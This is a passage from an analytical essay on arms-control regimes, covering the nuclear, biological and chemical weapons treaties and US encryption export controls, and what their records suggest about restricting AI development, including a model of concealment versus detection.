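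The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, and Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares it in its early years to a white picket fence. France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all initially stayed out. Inspectors visited only the sites that governments declared, and they largely missed a big secret programme in Iraq until 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency then gained wider powers, but only in countries that agreed to them.

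Even so, the bomb spread much less than many people feared. In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, and later in the same news conference he mentioned 25, according to *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings* (Gard, 2012). There are nine today. Sokolski (2021) counts four of them outside the treaty (Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea), compared with none in 1970, though Israel had probably built its first weapons by then. Of the four, only North Korea had ever joined it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

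Some defectors were punished much more severely than others. North Korea has lived under heavy sanctions, and Israel bombed a secret Syrian reactor in 2007. Pakistan was punished less because the United States wanted its help in the Cold War. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said Washington still objected to the Pakistani programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

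The gap between 25 and nine does not measure what the treaty achieved. Kennedy was warning of a danger, not making a firm prediction, and the warning may have helped to prevent it. Yusuf finds that early forecasters put too much weight on which countries could build a bomb and too little on which wanted one. Some of the countries they worried about would not have built one even without the treaty.

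### Sanctions and collusion

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the treaty's enforcers achieved more than their record suggests. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, sanctions have deterred countries that depend on the United States from starting nuclear programmes, though they have failed to stop programmes already under way. Suppose ten governments are considering a bomb. Eight rely on American trade and protection and drop the idea, while the other two go ahead and carry on after Washington punishes them. Anyone who studies only the sanctions that Washington imposed will count the two failures but not the eight governments that were deterred.

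Miller supports this with statistics for 1950 to 2000 and with the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. Julia Macdonald, who reviewed his later book for ISSF, found the argument convincing. The argument still depends on judging who would have started a programme without the threat, which nobody can observe directly. If Miller is right, sanctions on AI should work best on countries and companies that depend on American technology and have not yet built their own, a stage that China's leading developers are well past.

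Coe and Vaynman give a second explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). Most countries would rather go without the bomb as long as their neighbours do too, so they comply voluntarily. A few want it regardless and have to be coerced, which is feasible only because there are so few of them. If the superpowers can police ten countries, for example, the regime survives when five want the bomb and collapses when thirty do. Even a few defections can lead to collapse, because each country that gets away with building a bomb gives its neighbours a reason to want one.

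The superpowers had to cooperate, both to share the burden and because neither wanted to restrain its allies while the other armed its own. Coe and Vaynman attribute their willingness to cooperate to trouble with newly nuclear allies, France for the United States and China for the Soviet Union. They find support for the theory in data on how the superpowers reacted when countries refused to join the treaty or broke it, and they conclude that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

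In *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts the article's account of the superpowers' motives. He thinks they reached an agreement because each could now destroy the other, and because Moscow worried above all about a German bomb. Macdonald accepts the argument but asks whether it still applies when there is only one superpower, or when China is the second.

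Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that American nonproliferation policy is losing its effect. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (January 2026) warns that great-power rivalry is eroding the cooperation behind the nonproliferation treaty. An AI regime would need similar cooperation between the United States and China from the start, but each is currently trying to outbuild the other.

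### A total ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, make or keep biological weapons. Members may still grow the same organisms for vaccines and other peaceful purposes. A total ban on weapons therefore does not make cheating easier to recognise, because a tank of anthrax bacteria may be lawful or unlawful depending on its purpose. The treaty also has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

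The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and violated it from the start. Its secret programme, much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat, eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for years outsiders could not prove otherwise. The scale of the programme became clear only after 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

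The Soviet Union thus cheated for about 17 years with almost no penalty. An observer in 1978 would probably have called the treaty a success, because there was no sign that anyone was breaking it. Few countries are under serious suspicion today, but that is also weak evidence of compliance, because nobody inspects any of them. Members spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

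### A total ban with inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, members must declare their stocks and destroy them while inspectors watch. Chemical companies report how they use certain ingredients and accept inspections. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, nearly all of it Russian or American. The United States destroyed the last of these weapons in July 2023. A few countries, including Egypt and North Korea, never joined.

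Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under the threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but inspectors kept finding gaps in its declaration. International investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine on several occasions. Chlorine is especially hard to control because water treatment plants need it.

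The United States launched missiles at a Syrian air base in 2017, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018. Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation. The treaty's members suspended Syria's vote only in 2021, and President Bashar al-Assad stayed in power until a rebellion overthrew him in December 2024. Syria faced harsher consequences for its violations than the Soviet Union had, but they were not enough to stop the violations.

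Small secret stocks are another weakness of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2017. The following year, someone used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

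### Encryption that anyone could copy

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a number, and each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. In the early 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. Americans could use any encryption at home, but companies could generally export only products with keys of up to 40 bits, which intelligence agencies could break. Exporting stronger products required a licence, which foreign banks, for instance, could obtain.

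In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with far stronger encryption than US export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The release was easy to detect, but prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. His supporters also printed the program's code in books, which the export rules did not cover, and scanned the pages in Europe.

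The limit on key length also became outdated. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days, mostly using idle time on about 120 workstations. The government then allowed 56-bit keys for companies that promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys as 40-bit keys, so the same computers would have needed more than 1,400 years to break one. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

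American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign rivals that sold strong encryption, and online commerce needed it everywhere. In January 2000 the government let them export most commercial encryption after a single review.

The export controls had some success in the nine years after PGP appeared, because most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser, and for much of that time it was the weak version. The controls also left a security weakness that outlasted them. In 2015, researchers showed that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick them into using it and then break it.

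### What best explains the difference

| Regime | Rule | Inspections | Scarce physical input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | International ownership | Proposed | Material for bombs | Never took effect |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Partial | Yes, stronger since the 1990s | Material for bombs | One member left and built a bomb |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Total ban | None | Few, though skill is scarce | The Soviet Union cheated for about 17 years |
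| Chemical Weapons Convention | Total ban | Yes | Some ingredients, in large amounts | Declared stocks destroyed; Syria cheated |
| US encryption controls | Partial | None | None | Collapsed about nine years after PGP |

How strict a control was explains little by itself about how well it held. The biological and chemical bans were both total but had very different records, and so did the nuclear and cryptographic controls, which were both partial. The theory that demanding agreements need more enforcement fits the biological ban, which was demanding and had no enforcement, but the chemical ban was just as demanding and did better.

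Verification looks more important. Comparing the biological and chemical weapons bans is the closest thing here to a fair test, since both forbid a whole class of weapons and they differ mainly in their inspections. But inspectors could not stop Syria, North Korea's programme was widely known before it tested a bomb, and the encryption controls would have failed even with perfect detection.

The clearest difference between the two extremes, nuclear weapons and encryption, is in the physical inputs they need. A country cannot make a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either requires conspicuous plants or outside help. Encryption needs only a computer. But scarcity can't fully explain the difference, because nuclear projects that began after 1970 have tended to take longer and fail more often than earlier ones, even though the necessary knowledge and equipment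 had become easier to get. Poor management, political pressure and weak motives must account for some of the delays and failures.

The weapons also differ in usefulness, which makes the comparison harder. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little military need for biological ones. Gas is of limited use against soldiers with masks and protective suits. No nuclear power has accepted a total ban on nuclear weapons. Regimes form more easily when the weapon is less useful, so a treaty's good record may be due more to the weapon's limited usefulness than to the treaty itself.

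Four cases cannot settle the question. Strictness, verification and scarcity can each be present or absent, which makes eight combinations, or sixteen if usefulness is added. Four regimes can show at most four of them. The cases are also famous, so restrictions that failed quietly or never got started are missing. At most, these cases support the conjecture that inspections help when there is something physical to inspect, and work best on countries with little reason to cheat.

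### How far the analogy to AI holds

AI differs most from nuclear weapons in how easily it can be copied. A country with a perfect bomb design still has to produce the material for every bomb, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Published weights are therefore much more like the encryption program PGP, except that running a large model takes expensive chips. Nuclear weapons are a better comparison before the weights are published, because training a frontier model takes a large, expensive facility that few can build.

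Some stages of development are also easier to detect than others. Nuclear inspectors concentrate on the production of nuclear material because weapons can be assembled in small laboratories, as Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. Chips and large training runs are the AI counterpart of that material. But physics sets a minimum amount of work for enriching enough uranium for a given bomb. No such minimum is known for AI, so better algorithms can keep shrinking the facilities that inspectors have to find.

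AI is closest to encryption in its civilian value. Countries can do without nuclear power, and chemical companies can report a list of ingredients without much loss. But banks and shops could not do business online without strong encryption, and their demand helped to end the controls. AI models that can hack are likewise most useful to people who defend software. The vetted-access programmes of 2026 meet some of this demand, much as licences for foreign banks did in the 1990s, though the encryption controls ended anyway.

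Using biological capabilities to cause harm still requires materials and laboratory work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and no treaty obligations, but it failed to make an effective anthrax weapon before it killed 13 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its difficulties suggest that the need for practical skill was a barrier. An AI model that could teach this skill would weaken that barrier, so past failures offer only limited reassurance.

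The number of capable actors matters because each one might defect. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced treaty members that know how to make material for bombs but have not built a bomb. They assume each has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year, which gives about a 5% chance that at least one of the ten will. Only a few companies can train the best AI models, but many more can train equally capable ones a year or two later, and anyone can download a model whose weights have been published.

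### Concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog also model a race between technologies that help a country build a bomb secretly and technologies that help others find out. They put AI in the first group because it could replace scarce experts, so their results apply to access controls on AI only by analogy.

Each side gets a score. Concealment starts at P = 20 and can't exceed 120, while detection starts at D = 50. The chance of detecting a secret programme is

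0.1 + 0.9/(1 + e^(0.4(P − D))).

In the model, the chance of detecting a secret attempt is about 98% if detection is 10 points ahead of concealment and about 12% if it is 10 points behind. Because the chance drops sharply between the two, the outcome depends mainly on when concealment overtakes detection. If a secret attempt occurs every 20 years on average, each year after that date adds about 0.045 undetected attempts.

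In the model, concealment improves steadily because commercial demand drives it, while detection improves in jumps because governments tend to pay for it after a crisis, as they did after the discoveries in Iraq. Allison and Herzog compare modest upgrades to detection in years 3 and 7 with a "moonshot" of three larger upgrades in years 1, 3 and 6. The moonshot also makes detection more sensitive to a lead. The overtaking dates below follow from Allison and Herzog's formulas.

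| Concealment initially doubles about every | Overtakes detection with modest upgrades | Chance of an undetected attempt within ten years | Overtakes detection with the moonshot | Chance of an undetected attempt within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | Year 6.3 | 16% | Not within ten years | 0.3% |
| 25 months | Year 4.4 | 23% | Year 7.2 | 12% |
| 7 months | Year 1.1 | 33% | Year 1.4 | 32% |

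Better detection almost eliminates the danger if concealment improves slowly, but hardly helps if it improves fast. The danger is greater if countries notice that they could escape detection. When attempts become up to four times as frequent once concealment is far ahead of detection, the chance in the fastest case rises from 33% to 76%, and the moonshot lowers it only to 59%. In that case, Allison and Herzog would put more effort into restricting the enabling technologies and giving countries fewer reasons to want a bomb.

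These results depend heavily on numbers that Allison and Herzog chose for plausibility, as they acknowledge. The moonshot fails in the fastest case largely because it raises detection only to 82, while concealment can reach 120. They justify the assumed rate of attempts by citing the four secret programmes discovered after 1991, a count that necessarily excludes any never discovered. The model also doesn't cover what happens after detection.

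AI has a similar contest between ways around restrictions, such as cheaper training, better distillation and cleverer smuggling, and ways to enforce them, such as chip registers, account monitoring and inspections. The ways around restrictions have improved quickly, while enforcement has advanced intermittently. For example, the American rule of November 2026 on chips in foreign data centres came years after Chinese companies had begun renting them.

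AI could also involve far more attempts than nuclear weapons have. If 100 companies could each build a forbidden capability, and each had a 5% chance of trying in any year, there would be about five attempts a year. Monitoring that caught 90% of them would still miss one every two years on average, and the chance of missing at least one in the first year would be 39%. At the nuclear rate of one attempt every 20 years, the chance of missing at least one would take a century to reach 39% with the same monitoring.
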